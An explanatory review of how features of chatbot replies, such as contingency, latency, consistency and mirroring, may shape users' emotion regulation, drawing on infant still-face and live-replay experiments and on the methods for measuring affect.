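# Which properties of AI responsiveness drive emotional regulation in users

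## What emotion regulation is, and which features of a reply can be measured

Emotion regulation means changing how strong an emotion is, how long it lasts or how it shows, so that a person can function. People do it alone, by taking a walk or rethinking what happened, and with others' help, as when a parent rocks an infant or a friend listens on the phone. Many now do it with a chatbot, a program that converses in text or speech. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of people who use AI for emotional support at around 25%.

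How the chatbot responds partly determines whether such a conversation calms a user or makes things worse. Replies vary in how closely they fit the message, how quickly they come, whether they echo the user's feeling or keep an even tone, and how consistent they are from day to day. Psychologists have long studied similar features in interactions between infants and caregivers and between adult partners, and most of their measures also work on chat logs.

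Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot at one in the morning. She will get a biopsy result at nine and cannot stop imagining the worst. The chatbot might answer that waiting is dreadful, that anyone would be frightened, and that she can keep talking as long as she likes. It might instead send six tips for better sleep. Or it might acknowledge her fear in a sentence, then ask what she knows so far and what she would say to a friend in the same position.

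The list of tips would probably get the lowest rating. In *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of how people perceive empathy in long conversations with an AI agent, one participant found it "really helpful" that the agent acknowledged the anxiety before giving advice. Another, who had written about a boss, rated a reply "Very poor" because it jumped straight to solutions. But these ratings only measure what users thought of the reply, and many other things about the woman's night could matter more.

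### Four outcomes

A user may feel better within minutes of reading the reply. She may also settle faster, which is a separate outcome because two people can both be calm by two o'clock even if one took ten minutes and the other took fifty. She may cope better on the next bad night without opening the chatbot. And she may like the chatbot, trust it and want to come back.

Ratings before and after a chat capture the immediate change. Measuring how quickly a person settles takes repeated measurements, so that a researcher can time the return from the peak to a workable level. Later coping can be measured only in a later episode that the person handles alone. Children ordinarily develop this ability with age. *Effects of Maternal Depression and Sensitivity on Infant Emotion Regulation* (Manian, Nyivih and colleagues, 2025) describes how infants rely on caregivers in the first months, begin to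 soothe and distract themselves at around five or six months, and gradually move towards regulating themselves. A chatbot's design doesn't guarantee a similar shift, so a user could calm down with its help every night for a year without getting better at doing so alone.

Evidence from human support suggests that liking and relief do not always go together. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, people wrote about a stressful event and then received a message. Those who got an empathic message felt slightly closer to its sender than those who got one inviting them to see the event differently (2.73 against 2.28), though this difference may be due to chance (p = .073). Yet the second kind of message was the one that lowered distress, and its effect depended on how people had written about the event beforehand.

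Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, argued that the benefit of talking depends on the manner of sharing. According to *As Strong as We Are United*, their account holds that comfort and validation bring temporary relief, while help in rethinking the event reduces its impact considerably. If so, the comforting reply should help the woman with the biopsy that night, and the reframing reply should help her more afterwards. This prediction is based on human listeners and needs to be tested with chatbots.

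Some chatbot studies do measure the outcomes separately. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a lasting fall in distress after a single session, with a follow-up at seven days. When asked whether they would recommend it, users gave the chatbot 7.92 out of 10, against 5.80 for a control app that only gave people surveys. On their own, these ratings would show little more than that people prefer a conversation to a questionnaire.

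Liking also depends on things unrelated to the reply. Shi and colleagues let people choose a human or an AI listener, then assigned them one at random. Both kinds of listener received the same written instruction to be supportive and empathetic. After five minutes of text chat, the AI was rated higher than the human only among people who had chosen an AI. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, whichever listener they had first wanted. Participants rated empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and their wish to continue, but these ratings do not show whether anyone felt calmer.

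### Regulation, affect and perceived responsiveness

The psychologist James Gross defined emotion regulation as the processes by which people influence which emotions they have, when they have them, and how they experience and express them. *"Emotional regulation" or "affective regulation"?* quotes this definition and adds that regulation mainly affects an emotion's intensity and duration. It also counts harmful means, such as drug use, as regulation, so something that calms a person is not necessarily good for them. Regulation can also mean raising arousal. Wass, Mirza and Smith (2024), in *Understanding allostasis*, recorded twelve-month-olds at home for a day and found that infants who regulated themselves more in the laboratory also raised their arousal when it was low.

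Dysregulation is emotion that keeps rising, does not return to a workable level, or can be settled only with outside help the person didn't need before. Psychologists call it co-regulation when two people's emotions influence each other over time in a way that returns both to a stable level. Butler and Randall (2013) proposed formal criteria for co-regulation in *Emotional coregulation in close relationships*.

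All these processes act on affect, the momentary feeling. Psychologists commonly describe it by valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (calm or activated). The woman at one in the morning is in an unpleasant, activated state. If a reply moved her from panic to hopelessness, her arousal would fall but she would be no better off, so a study that measures only one of the two dimensions can be misleading.

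Perceived responsiveness is a person's feeling that a partner understands, validates and cares about them. *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023) treats it as a judgement the person makes after disclosing something and hearing the answer. *Adult attachment and relationship satisfaction among young adults* measured it with a common twelve-item scale that includes statements such as "My partner truly listens to me". One item is about timely responses, so the score partly reflects speed. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured the perceived responsiveness of chatbots with six items (understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted, cared for), and measured trust and the wish to return separately.

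A perceived responsiveness score depends on the user as well as the reply. Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which people saw less empathy in a response when it was labeled as coming from an AI. Perceived responsiveness may well help a person calm down, but it is a belief about the partner, so researchers also have to measure whether the person calms down.

### How researchers measure affect, and what each method misses

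The most obvious way to measure a change in emotion is to ask people how they feel. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), users of a companion agent rated their valence, arousal and dominance (how far in control they felt) from 1 to 9 before and after guided conversations, and all three ratings shifted. Attributing such a shift to the agent's replies requires a comparison group, because people who write when they feel worst tend to feel better an hour later whatever the reply. The timing of the questions also matters. Munin, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, note that the peak and end of an experience influence what people report afterwards, while asking them repeatedly can dampen their ratings.

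Numerical ratings can also be too coarse. Bång, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales*, sent people to a church, a shopping mall or a park, or showed them a video of one. Before and after, participants filled in a standard twenty-item mood scale and described how they felt in five short phrases. The researchers tested how well a statistical model could predict each person's assigned place from these answers, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among people who went in person, the best model scored 0.69 from the phrases and 0.53 from the scale. Among those who watched a video, the scores were close, at 0.74 and 0.72. Some of the advantage could come from words that gave the place away, but with such words removed, the score from the phrases was still at least 0.65. Chatbot studies may therefore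 benefit from asking users to describe how they feel in a sentence as well as rate it.

Observers can code people's behaviour without interrupting them. Wass and colleagues had observers score infants' facial expressions on a five-point scale for each five-second interval, along with acts such as looking away or touching themselves. A second observer checked a tenth of the recordings. Repeated scores like these show how behaviour changes over time, which is necessary for measuring whether someone settles faster. However, this method misses emotions that people hide, as adults often do, and a typed chat provides no face to code.

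Heart-rate measures are less objective than they look. Heart rate variability, the variation in time between one heartbeat and the next, tends to be higher in people who regulate emotion well. Vroemen, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally induced mood changes and simultaneously changing heart rate variability (HRV)*, showed 82 adults a pleasant or an unpleasant picture and then one of the opposite kind. Variability was higher when the first picture was pleasant. It stayed at the same level after the switch, even though participants reported a larger change of mood at the second picture. The researchers concede that the ten-second segments may have been too short to measure variability reliably, but a chat that changes a user's mood within five minutes would pose the same problem.

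Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, observe that experiments provide little evidence that felt emotion and bodily signals move together. *Heart rate variability in police research* adds that even a sigh can substantially alter a heart rate variability reading, and that speech changes how people breathe. A user who talks aloud to a voice assistant would therefore show changes unrelated to being soothed.

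Text classifiers, programs that estimate emotion from words, are the easiest option because the chat log already exists. Munin and colleagues tested several that rely on word lists. In 193 spoken stories about emotional events, each about two minutes long, the programs' valence scores correlated with the speakers' own ratings at 0.51 to 0.64. In more than 3,300 transcripts of half-hour conversations between strangers, the programs' scores showed no consistent correlation with self-report. A chat about a biopsy resembles the stories in subject and the conversations in form, so it is hard to say which result applies. Any classifier is also limited to what the user expresses. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* points out that people exaggerate, conceal and joke. A user who writes "I'm fine, thanks" may have given up.

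### What happens in one turn of a chat

Today's chatbots run on language models, programs that have learned to continue a piece of text by training on a great deal of it. When the user sends a message, the software adds it to the conversation so far and to instructions from the company that runs the service. The model uses this combined text, called the context, to produce its reply one word or part of a word at a time, so the user waits for the first word and then usually watches the rest appear.

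The instructions set the chatbot's manner, and one sentence in them can make it warmer or terser for every user. If the service saves notes from earlier sessions and adds them to the context, the chatbot can refer to last week's scan. Otherwise it starts afresh. The model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same message can get different replies. The company also sometimes replaces the model with a new version, which may have a different manner from the one a user is used to.

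Unlike human partners, a chatbot almost always replies. In *The functional architecture of mother-infant communication*, mothers responded to only 20 to 33% of what their infants did in the first two months of life. Getting any response from a person is therefore informative, and the still-face procedure, in which a caregiver goes blank and silent, works by withholding that response. For a chatbot, the feature to measure is whether the content of the reply depends on the user's message.

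### Contingency, latency, consistency and mirroring

Contingency is how much one party's behaviour depends on what the other has just done. Its effect on emotion probably outlasts the conversation. The review *Controlling unwanted memories* describes an experiment in which people told an unpleasant memory to a listener who answered them. The memory became less emotionally intense, both immediately and a week later, whereas telling the story in private had no such effect.

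Research on how people learn about causes supplies a simple formula. Call anything that invites an answer a bid. Then

contingency = P(response given a bid) − P(response given no bid)

In a chat log, we can call a message that expresses distress a bid, and a reply that addresses distress a response. Suppose coders sort forty exchanges as follows.

| | Reply addresses distress | Reply does not |
|---|---|---|
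| Message expresses distress | 16 | 4 |
| Message does not | 6 | 14 |

The chatbot addresses distress after 16 of 20 distressed messages, or 0.8, and after 6 of 20 others, or 0.3, so its contingency is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Contingency ranges from −1, when a chatbot addresses distress after all non-distressed messages and no distressed ones, to +1, when it does the reverse. A chatbot that opened every reply with a line about how hard things must be would score 1 − 1 = 0, because it would address distress after every message of either kind.

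The raw rate can mislead because a mother who talks a lot will often happen to speak just after her infant does. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Event‐Based Analyses to Assess Maternal Contingent Responses*, analysed day-long home audio of 56 infants and their mothers. Mothers spoke within two seconds of 36% of the infants' non-distress sounds in the most talkative stretches, compared with 30% over all the stretches studied. But a measure that corrects for how much the mother was talking anyway, on a scale from −1 to +1, was lower in the talkative stretches (0.08) than overall (0.16).

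The formula applies only to yes-or-no events and measures influence in one direction, from the user's message to the reply. It also does not measure quality, so a clumsy answer to distress counts as much as a good one.

Latency is the time between the end of one party's turn and the start of the other's reply. In a chat log, it is the time stamp of the reply's first word minus the time stamp of the user's message. If the log records only when the reply was completed, the figure also includes the time the chatbot took to write it, which makes longer replies look slower to start.

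Consistency is how similarly a partner responds to the same thing across turns, sessions and model versions. A researcher can measure it by finding messages that recur in nearly the same words ("can't sleep again"), having coders rate each reply for qualities such as warmth and directness, and checking how widely the ratings spread. Consistency is easy to mistake for contingency. *Parental Antecedents of Locus of Control of Reinforcement* points out that parents can behave very reliably regardless of what the child did. Similarly, a chatbot that sent the same six sleep tips every night, whatever the user wrote, would be consistent but not contingent.

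Mirroring is expressing back an emotion that resembles the other person's. In discussing infants and mothers, *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* distinguishes mirroring, which concerns how alike two expressions are, from contingency, which concerns their sequence. A calm reply to a panicked message can depend entirely on that message without mirroring it. A researcher can measure mirroring by scoring each message and its reply for valence and arousal on the same scale and taking the distance between them, with a smaller distance meaning closer mirroring. The scoring needs care because a classifier will register fear in a reply like "that sounds terrifying," even though the sentence describes the user's fear.

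## What infants do when a caregiver stops responding

A chat log can show how closely a chatbot's replies depend on the user's messages, but not whether this dependence calms the user. To find that out, a researcher has to remove the dependence for a while and watch how the person reacts. Edward Tronick and his colleagues did this with infants in an experiment published in 1978. A mother played with her baby, stopped responding while still facing the baby, and then played again. By 2009 more than 80 studies had used this still-face procedure.

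### Play, blank face, reunion

*Autonomic nervous system functioning assessed during the Still-Face Paradigm* (Jones-Mason, Alkon and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version of the procedure. Parent and infant sit about a metre apart for three episodes of two minutes each. In the first, the parent plays as they would at home. In the second, the parent looks at the infant with a neutral face and does not speak, touch or react. In the third, called the reunion, the parent starts playing again. The infants are usually about six months old, although researchers have tried the procedure with newborns three hours old and with children almost seven years old. Some researchers shorten the episodes to 45 seconds or add a second neutral-face episode, and others replace the parent with a stranger.

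Each infant serves as its own comparison. The play shows how the infant behaves when the parent responds normally, and the reunion shows whether it settles once the responses resume. Keeping a blank face in between can be difficult. Aureli, Grazia and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral and facial thermal variations in 3-to 4-month-old infants*, excluded six of 31 mothers because they made facial expressions when they were supposed to keep still.

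Coders then score the infant's behaviour from video. Li, Woudstra and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of the Still-Face Paradigm on Infant Behavior*, rated smiling, distress and gaze from 0 to 3 in each episode. For distress, 0 meant no fussing or crying, and 3 meant that the baby fussed or cried almost constantly. One rating per episode is quick to produce, but it can't show when the distress occurred within the episode.

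In *Universality without uniformity*, Wefers, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2022) coded gaze, facial expression and voice separately for every second, then calculated the share of seconds in which the baby looked at the adult, showed pleasure or showed distress. Aureli and colleagues also coded what babies did to comfort themselves, such as sucking a thumb or clasping their hands.

### What changes, and what lasts into the reunion

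*The Many Faces of the Still-Face Paradigm* (Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg, 2009) reports a series of meta-analyses of earlier studies. When the adult stopped responding, infants smiled less, looked at the adult less and showed more distress. This still-face effect appeared in boys and girls, in infants with and without developmental risks, and in episodes of different lengths.

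The reunion only partly reversed the effect. According to Li and colleagues' account of the meta-analysis, infants looked at the parent as much as they had during play. They smiled more than in the blank phase, but less than at the start. Their distress did not fall significantly and remained higher than during the first play episode. Psychologists call this persistence the carry-over effect.

For emotion regulation, the carry-over effect matters more than the initial reaction. An infant can look and even smile at its mother again while still distressed, so a researcher who measured only renewed engagement would conclude too early that the infant had recovered. Some of the lingering distress may come from tiredness, however, since by then the infant has been in a seat for several minutes.

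Giusti, Provenzi and Montirosso (2018) write in *The Face-to-Face Still-Face (FFSF) Paradigm in Clinical Settings* that the carry-over usually shows in the first moments of the reunion, and that mother and infant then gradually return to happy play. They think this resembles everyday interaction, in which small mismatches are common and the pair repeatedly repair them.

Most babies spend little of the blank phase crying. In Wefers and colleagues' experiment, the German infants at four and a half months looked at the adult in 45% of seconds during play and 26% during the blank phase. Between the two phases, pleasure fell from 22% to 10% of seconds and distress rose from 2% to 14%. For most of the blank phase, these babies were neither smiling nor upset.

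The infant's body also reacts. Jones-Mason and colleagues reviewed 33 studies that recorded heart rate or related signals in infants under one year old. Heart rate usually rose during the blank phase but did not always fall at the reunion. In *Respiratory Sinus Arrhythmia as an Index of Vagal Activity during Stress*, for instance, 23 infants averaged 135 beats a minute during play, 147 during the blank phase and 145 at the reunion. In one of the earliest studies, Stoller and Field (1982) saw infants' hearts slow at first and then speed up within seven seconds.

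The review also combined 14 sets of results on respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the part of heart rate variability that follows breathing. It drops when the vagus nerve, which slows the heart, becomes less active. On average, it fell during the blank phase and rose at the reunion.

The size of the fall varied widely, with effect sizes from 0.08 to 1.27. An effect size is the difference between two averages in units of the spread of scores, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Eight of the 14 falls were below 0.3, and in several studies about half of the infants showed no fall. Among infants from poor or otherwise high-risk families, the measure fell in the blank phase but did not rise at the reunion. Their bodies may take longer to settle, though changes in breathing can also affect the readings.

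### What else a blank face takes away

The still-face procedure can't show by itself that infants react to the loss of contingency, meaning that the mother's behavior no longer depends on theirs. When a mother goes blank, she stops responding to her baby, but she also stops smiling, talking, moving and touching, and the baby may miss any of these. Even if she had been smiling and singing at random, the baby might have enjoyed it and become less cheerful when it stopped.

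Researchers disagree about what upsets the infant. One explanation, described by Aureli and colleagues, is that the infant expects people to take turns and the adult violates that expectation. Another is that the adult had been helping to keep the infant's emotions steady and stops helping. One of Tronick's accounts is that the mother sends a contradictory message by facing the infant as if to interact and then refusing to. All three explanations predict less smiling and more distress, but only the first is mainly about contingency.

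Wefers and colleagues varied whether the infant lost facial or touch responses. They tested infants in the German city of Münster and Kichwa infants in rural Ecuador, whose mothers often carry them on their backs. In both places, the adult was a local woman the infants did not know. In the face-to-face version, she smiled and mirrored the infant's expressions without touching the infant, then made her face blank. In the touch version, she kept a neutral face and looked past the infant the whole time. She moved the infant's hands and feet in response to its own movements, picked it up and held it, then put it back in its seat and stopped touching it.

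The table gives the average share of seconds in which three-month-olds showed each behaviour, before and after the woman stopped interacting.

| | Münster infants | Kichwa infants |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face version: looking at the adult | 56% → 38% | 69% → 24% |
| Face-to-face version: pleasure | 29% → 11% | 25% → 8% |
| Face-to-face version: distress | 8% → 14% | 7% → 13% |
| Touch version: looking at the adult | 34% → 35% | 59% → 29% |
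| Touch version: pleasure | 15% → 13% | 21% → 5% |
| Touch version: distress | 5% → 21% | 6% → 22% |

Distress rose in the touch version even though the woman's face had been neutral from the start. An interruption can therefore upset infants without a friendly face turning blank. But these infants lost the comfort of being held and the woman's responses at the same moment, so the touch version doesn't isolate contingency either.

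### Live, replay, live

*Expectancies for social contingency in 2-month-olds* (Nadel, Carchon and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment by Murray and Trevarthen (1985). Infants of six to twelve weeks interacted with their mothers live over closed-circuit television, then saw a recording of their mothers from the live period. The mothers in the recording smiled, talked and moved just as before, but their behaviour no longer depended on what the infants were doing, and the infants became upset.

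This replay procedure should reduce the mother's score on the contingency formula to about zero. The recording contains as many smiles and words as the live period, but their timing is now unrelated to the infant's bids.

Critics objected that babies may simply get fussier over time. The replay came after the live period, so a baby who was tired of the session would look the same as one who missed its mother's responses.

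Nadel and colleagues tested this objection by adding a second live period after the replay. If the infants were only getting tired, their mood should have stayed low or worsened then. The researchers switched from live to replay and back without a visible break, so the infants could not be reacting to an interruption in the picture. They also chose a stretch of good maternal behaviour for the recording.

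During the replay, the two-month-olds smiled and looked at their mothers less, and frowned and closed their mouths more. When the live picture returned, seven of the ten showed more positive and less negative behaviour, and the group as a whole looked at their mothers significantly more. Growing fussiness can't explain this recovery.

Ten infants is a very small sample, and three of them did not recover. Another possible explanation is that the infants got bored with the replay, which repeated what they had already seen, and became interested again when their mothers did something new. Researchers could check this by showing a recording from a different day, which would be new to the infants but still unrelated to their behaviour.

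In *Expression of negative affect during face-to-face interaction*, Braarud and Stormark (2006) had infants of two to four months and their mothers interact over video in three live periods and two replay periods. In one kind of replay, the infant saw a recording of the mother. In the other, the mother saw a recording of the infant, so she was responding to things the infant had done earlier.

Braarud and Stormark then divided the infants into a calmer and a more distressed half. The calmer infants looked at their mothers more than at anything else during the live periods, but not during the replays. The more distressed infants showed no such difference. They may not have noticed that the responses had stopped fitting, or they may have been too upset to look at their mothers much during either. The researchers divided the infants by how they behaved during the experiment, so the comparison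 can't show whether distress caused the lack of a difference.

This result is relevant to chatbots because people who seek support are often upset. If distress also makes adults less sensitive to contingency, experiments with calm volunteers could misrepresent how upset users react. Distress might instead make adults more sensitive, so researchers would have to test distressed adults directly.

Contingency also affects how infants learn. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment in which nine-month-olds heard their mothers' voices either in response to their babbling or in recordings not timed to it. Only the infants who heard well-timed responses began to babble in patterns more like their mothers' speech. This supports the view that infants detect whether a response depends on them, but the finding concerns learning rather than calming.

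Dozens of studies show that infants, on average, react when a caregiver goes blank. It is plausible that they react specifically to the loss of contingency, and Nadel and colleagues' design supports this well, but the evidence comes from much smaller experiments with infants a few months old.

### Infants who stay calm

Individual infants vary widely, even though the average effect is reliable. Mesman, Linting and colleagues (2013), in *Robust patterns and individual variations*, tested 115 infants at three and six months and found that only a minority showed the expected pattern for distress and gaze. Jones-Mason and colleagues put that minority at between 4 and 17% of infants, counting only those who showed the expected change in both the blank phase and the reunion.

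Some infants notice the change and stay calm. Aureli and colleagues recruited 31 mother-infant pairs but left 19 out of the final analysis, mostly because of technical problems or because mothers moved their faces. When mothers kept their faces blank for one minute, the remaining 12 infants engaged less with them and looked around the room more, but did not protest more or comfort themselves more.

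The researchers also filmed the infants with a heat-sensitive camera, because stress usually cools the skin of the nose. Facial skin temperature rose instead, which Aureli and colleagues interpret as a sign that the infants were alert but not distressed. The finding is tentative because the study had 12 infants, but it shows why a study of contingency should measure attention and distress separately. A user may likewise notice that a chatbot has stopped following the conversation and feel mild irritation at most.

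It is unclear how far these differences reflect a lasting trait. In the 2013 study, infants' behaviour at three months did not predict their behaviour at six months. However, *Robust stability and physiological correlates of infants' patterns of regulatory behavior* reports stable patterns between three and nine months in 112 infants, who were grouped by whether they stayed socially positive, became inconsolable or comforted themselves. An infant's general way of coping may persist even when the amount of smiling or crying changes.

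The infant's history with the caregiver probably affects how it reacts. In the 2009 meta-analysis, infants of more sensitive mothers showed more positive affect during the blank phase. Infants who were happier and less distressed during this phase were also more likely to be securely attached at age one, meaning they used the parent as a reliable source of comfort. These are correlations, so a baby's temperament could influence both its behaviour in the experiment and how its mother treats it.

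### Differences between cultures

Most still-face research comes from North America and Western Europe, where parents and babies spend a lot of time face to face. In *Cultural Variation in Emotional Reactivity and Regulation in Infants*, Vreden, Ndyareeba and colleagues (2026) note that only one of the 39 studies in the 2009 meta-analysis included a non-Western population. They tested 138 ten-month-olds in rural Uganda, a Ugandan city and the UK.

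Infants at all three sites smiled less and looked at their mothers less when their mothers' faces went blank. Distress increased most in the UK and about half as much, on the study's scale, in urban Uganda. In rural Uganda, the increase was small and could have been due to chance.

Families at the rural site carry and hold their babies a lot and spend less time face to face with them, so the infants may have found a blank face less surprising. Or they may have learned to show less distress, or been better at soothing themselves. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from facial expressions and voices alone, so Vreden and colleagues recommend adding bodily measures.

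The comparison has other weaknesses. The sites differed in income, education and household size. Infants who disliked the stroller sat on a mat instead, including about half of the Ugandan infants but only 10% of the British ones. Seating affected how much distress infants showed overall, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. They did not analyse the reunion, so their results don't show how quickly infants in each place recovered.

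Li and colleagues found a similar division among 123 Dutch and 63 Chinese four-month-olds. Smiling and gaze changed as expected in both countries, but distress followed a different pattern in the Chinese infants. When infants were with their fathers rather than their mothers, their smiling changed less between episodes and their distress rose further at the reunion.

The experiment in Germany and Ecuador shows that infants can also react more strongly when they lose a kind of contact they are used to. When the woman stopped touching them, the Kichwa infants looked at her less and showed less pleasure, while the Münster infants did neither. Wefers and colleagues had predicted this because Kichwa infants have more bodily contact with their mothers. When the woman's face went blank, the Kichwa infants' gaze dropped more at three months, and the two groups did not differ reliably at four and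 a half months, although the researchers had expected the Münster infants to react more strongly. Familiarity therefore explains only part of the pattern. Across these studies, the most consistent result is that infants smile less at a blank face, and the least consistent is that they become more distressed.

### Infants of depressed mothers

Depression can make a mother less responsive for weeks or months. Some psychologists expected her infant to get used to this and so be less upset by a blank face. Graham, Blissett and colleagues tested this idea by combining seven studies in *Effects of Maternal Depression in the Still-Face Paradigm* (2018).

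The infants of depressed mothers showed the usual still-face effect. Their smiling, distress and gaze changed between episodes about as much as other infants' did. They also showed as much distress as other infants during the blank phase, so experience with an unresponsive mother did not seem to protect them.

They did differ in one respect, showing more positive affect during the blank phase. Graham and colleagues suggest that these infants may have learned to smile harder to win back their mothers' attention, or that they use smiling to control their own distress. Under either explanation, the smile would be a sign of effort, and an observer would be wrong to read it as contentment.

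This finding is less secure than the rest. It was the only significant result among nine comparisons of how much the two groups showed each behaviour in each episode. It also fits poorly with the finding that the two groups' smiling changed by similar amounts between episodes. Graham and colleagues could not include four further studies that met the criteria, because the data from one no longer existed, they could not reach the researchers on another, and the researchers on the other two declined to share their data. The studies also defined depression differently, from questionnaires to clinical diagnoses.

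### From infants to adults

If a chatbot stops in the middle of a reply, the woman waiting for her biopsy result may decide that the connection has dropped. She can reload the page, call a friend or put her phone away. An infant in a seat can't explain why its mother's face has gone blank, and it can't leave. It also depends on her for food and comfort, so her silence may matter to it in a way that a chatbot's silence doesn't to most adults.

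But an adult's explanation for a silence can also make it more painful. Someone who confides in a friend and gets no answer may conclude that she has said something shameful. A pause can therefore upset an adult more or less than it would an infant, depending on what the adult thinks it means, so the size of the effect in infants doesn't predict its size in users. The still-face experiments also don't show that a delay of a few seconds harms anyone, since they tested at least 45 seconds of complete unresponsiveness from someone in full view.

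The infant research justifies testing whether contingency affects adults' emotions separately from friendliness or the amount of attention. It also provides a method, in which the partner's behaviour stays the same but stops depending on what the other person does, and then depends on it again. The carry-over effect is a reason to keep measuring distress after the partner starts responding again, even if the person seems fully engaged.

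The replay is the closer comparison for chatbots, because a chatbot can easily produce a fluent, warm reply that would suit almost any message. An infant watching a replay has to detect the problem from the timing of its mother's smiles and sounds, while a chatbot user can detect it from the meaning of the reply, for example when she writes that she is afraid of the result and the chatbot congratulates her on taking care of her health.

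## How closely a caregiver tracks an infant, and why closer is not always better

The replay experiments show what happens when contingency disappears, but not whether more contingency is always better. Several psychologists have argued that infants do best with a partner who follows them closely but not perfectly. On their view, a baby who settles when its mother answers some of its sounds and movements wouldn't settle even faster if she answered all of them immediately.

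### Perfect and imperfect contingency

When a baby kicks, it sees its leg move at the same instant it feels the movement, every time. When the baby smiles, its mother may smile back a moment later, in her own way, or not at all. The contingency formula would give the leg's movement a score of 1 and the mother's response a score between 0 and 1.

The psychologists György Gergely and John Watson argued that infants use this difference to tell themselves apart from other people. An infant that detects perfect contingency learns that it is watching its own body, while high but imperfect contingency is a sign that someone else is responding. They proposed that infants are most interested in perfect contingency for the first two or three months, while they find out what their bodies can do, and then become more interested in people.

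*The origins of 12-month attachment* (Beebe, Jaffe and colleagues, 2010) describes a test of this shift in which mother and infant sit side by side, separated by a barrier, facing a mirror that shows them both. Infants prefer to interact with their own reflection for the first two to three months, and with their mother's after that. In an experiment by Bahrick and Watson (1985), five-month-olds looked longer at a video of legs that moved independently of theirs than at live video of their own legs.

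Neither result establishes that infants prefer imperfect contingency. A mother's reflection differs from the baby's in many ways besides its timing, and an older baby may find her face more interesting. The second video in the leg experiment had no contingency, so the experiment couldn't test for a preference for imperfect contingency. Maister, Hodossy and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Self or (M)other?* that later leg experiments gave mixed results, with infants sometimes preferring the live video and sometimes showing no preference. They suggest that babies who recognise their own legs may look at the other video because it is new.

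Infants also remain interested in perfect contingency after three months. Maister and colleagues cite an experiment in which infants of seven and ten months watched a doll's legs being stroked while someone stroked their own. They preferred to watch when the strokes matched. There is therefore much better evidence that infants can tell perfect contingency from none than that their preference switches at three months.

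### Why an exact copy might alarm

Gergely and Watson (1996), in *The social biofeedback theory of parental affect-mirroring*, applied the same reasoning to emotions. In biofeedback training, an adult watches a display of something like heart rate and gradually learns to notice and influence it. Gergely and Watson proposed that a parent's face serves as this display for an infant's feelings. An expression that appears whenever the baby is distressed gives it a visible sign of a state it can't see directly.

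A distressed face normally belongs to a distressed person, so if a baby cries after an injection and its father looks just as frightened, the baby can't tell that he is only reflecting its fear. If his frightened look makes the baby cry harder and he copies that too, the exchange amplifies the baby's distress.

Marked mirroring is the proposed solution. The father exaggerates a pout, or says "oh, that hurt!" in a soft, sing-song voice. The expression differs from his real distress, so the infant does not take it as the father's own feeling, which Gergely and Watson call referential decoupling. The infant connects the expression to its own state because it depends on what the infant has just done, which they call anchoring. The infant also learns that the expression does not have the usual consequences. For example, a parent who playfully reflects its anger will not act angrily.

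On this account, the infant calms partly because it discovers that its own behaviour controls the parent's display, and having an effect is pleasant in itself. The display has to resemble the infant's emotion closely enough for the infant to connect the two, but differ enough that the infant doesn't mistake it for the parent's own emotion. A parent who beamed at a crying baby would avoid alarming it but would not be reflecting its distress.

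### Which responses infants build on

In *The functional architecture of mother-infant communication*, Lynne Murray and her colleagues compared the form of mothers' responses with their frequency. They filmed 20 mothers and their infants at home for three minutes when the infants were one, three, five, seven and nine weeks old. For each smile, sound, sneeze or cry, they recorded whether the mother responded within two seconds and how. She might mirror the infant or respond negatively, for instance with an angry face. She might also mark the behaviour, which here meant drawing attention to it, for example by raising her eyebrows, with or without a smile. Unlike marked mirroring, this doesn't require her to show the infant's emotion.

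Murray and colleagues found that infants made their next social expression, such as a smile or coo, after an average of 6.9 seconds if the mother had responded to the last one and 8.8 seconds if she had ignored it. But responding made no detectable difference once they accounted for whether the mother had marked the expression with a smile.

The results over two-week intervals were similar. The share of behaviours that a mother responded to did not predict how social her infant would be at the next visit. Infants became more social if their mothers had mirrored their social expressions more often, and mirroring had about twice the effect of marking with a smile. Marking without a smile and negative responses both preceded smaller gains. Mothers mirrored only about 15% of the infants' social expressions, so a small amount may be enough.

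These findings support half of the theory, because the form of a response mattered more than its rate. That is a reason not to rely on the contingency score alone. But the findings provide little evidence about calming, because the researchers filmed calm, alert infants and counted social behaviour rather than measuring time to settle. Mothers also mirrored fewer than 8% of expressions of distress, so the study contains few examples of mirrored distress, the theory's main subject. The mothers were not assigned to respond in a particular way, so some other quality of those who mirrored most could explain the gains.

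### Infants who prefer a closer match

If infants learn about other people from imperfect contingency, those who get less of it at home might stay more interested in perfect contingency. Markova and Legerstee (2006) tested three-month-olds with their mothers. According to Maister and colleagues, infants whose mothers were less attuned to their feelings looked more when their mothers imitated them than when their mothers interacted with them naturally. Infants of highly attuned mothers looked more during natural interaction.

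Maister and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in 21 infants of six to eight months. Each infant watched two side-by-side videos of a brush stroking its mother's cheek. An experimenter stroked the infant's cheek in time with one video, while the other ran three seconds behind. On average, infants looked at the matching video for 5.4 seconds per trial and at the delayed one for 4.4 seconds. When the videos showed a stranger, they had no clear preference.

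The researchers had also filmed each pair playing, and observers rated the mother's and infant's affect each second. The researchers then calculated how closely one partner's affect followed the other's within seven seconds. The average was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Infants whose play was less coordinated more strongly preferred the matching video, with correlations of −0.63 for valence and −0.52 for arousal.

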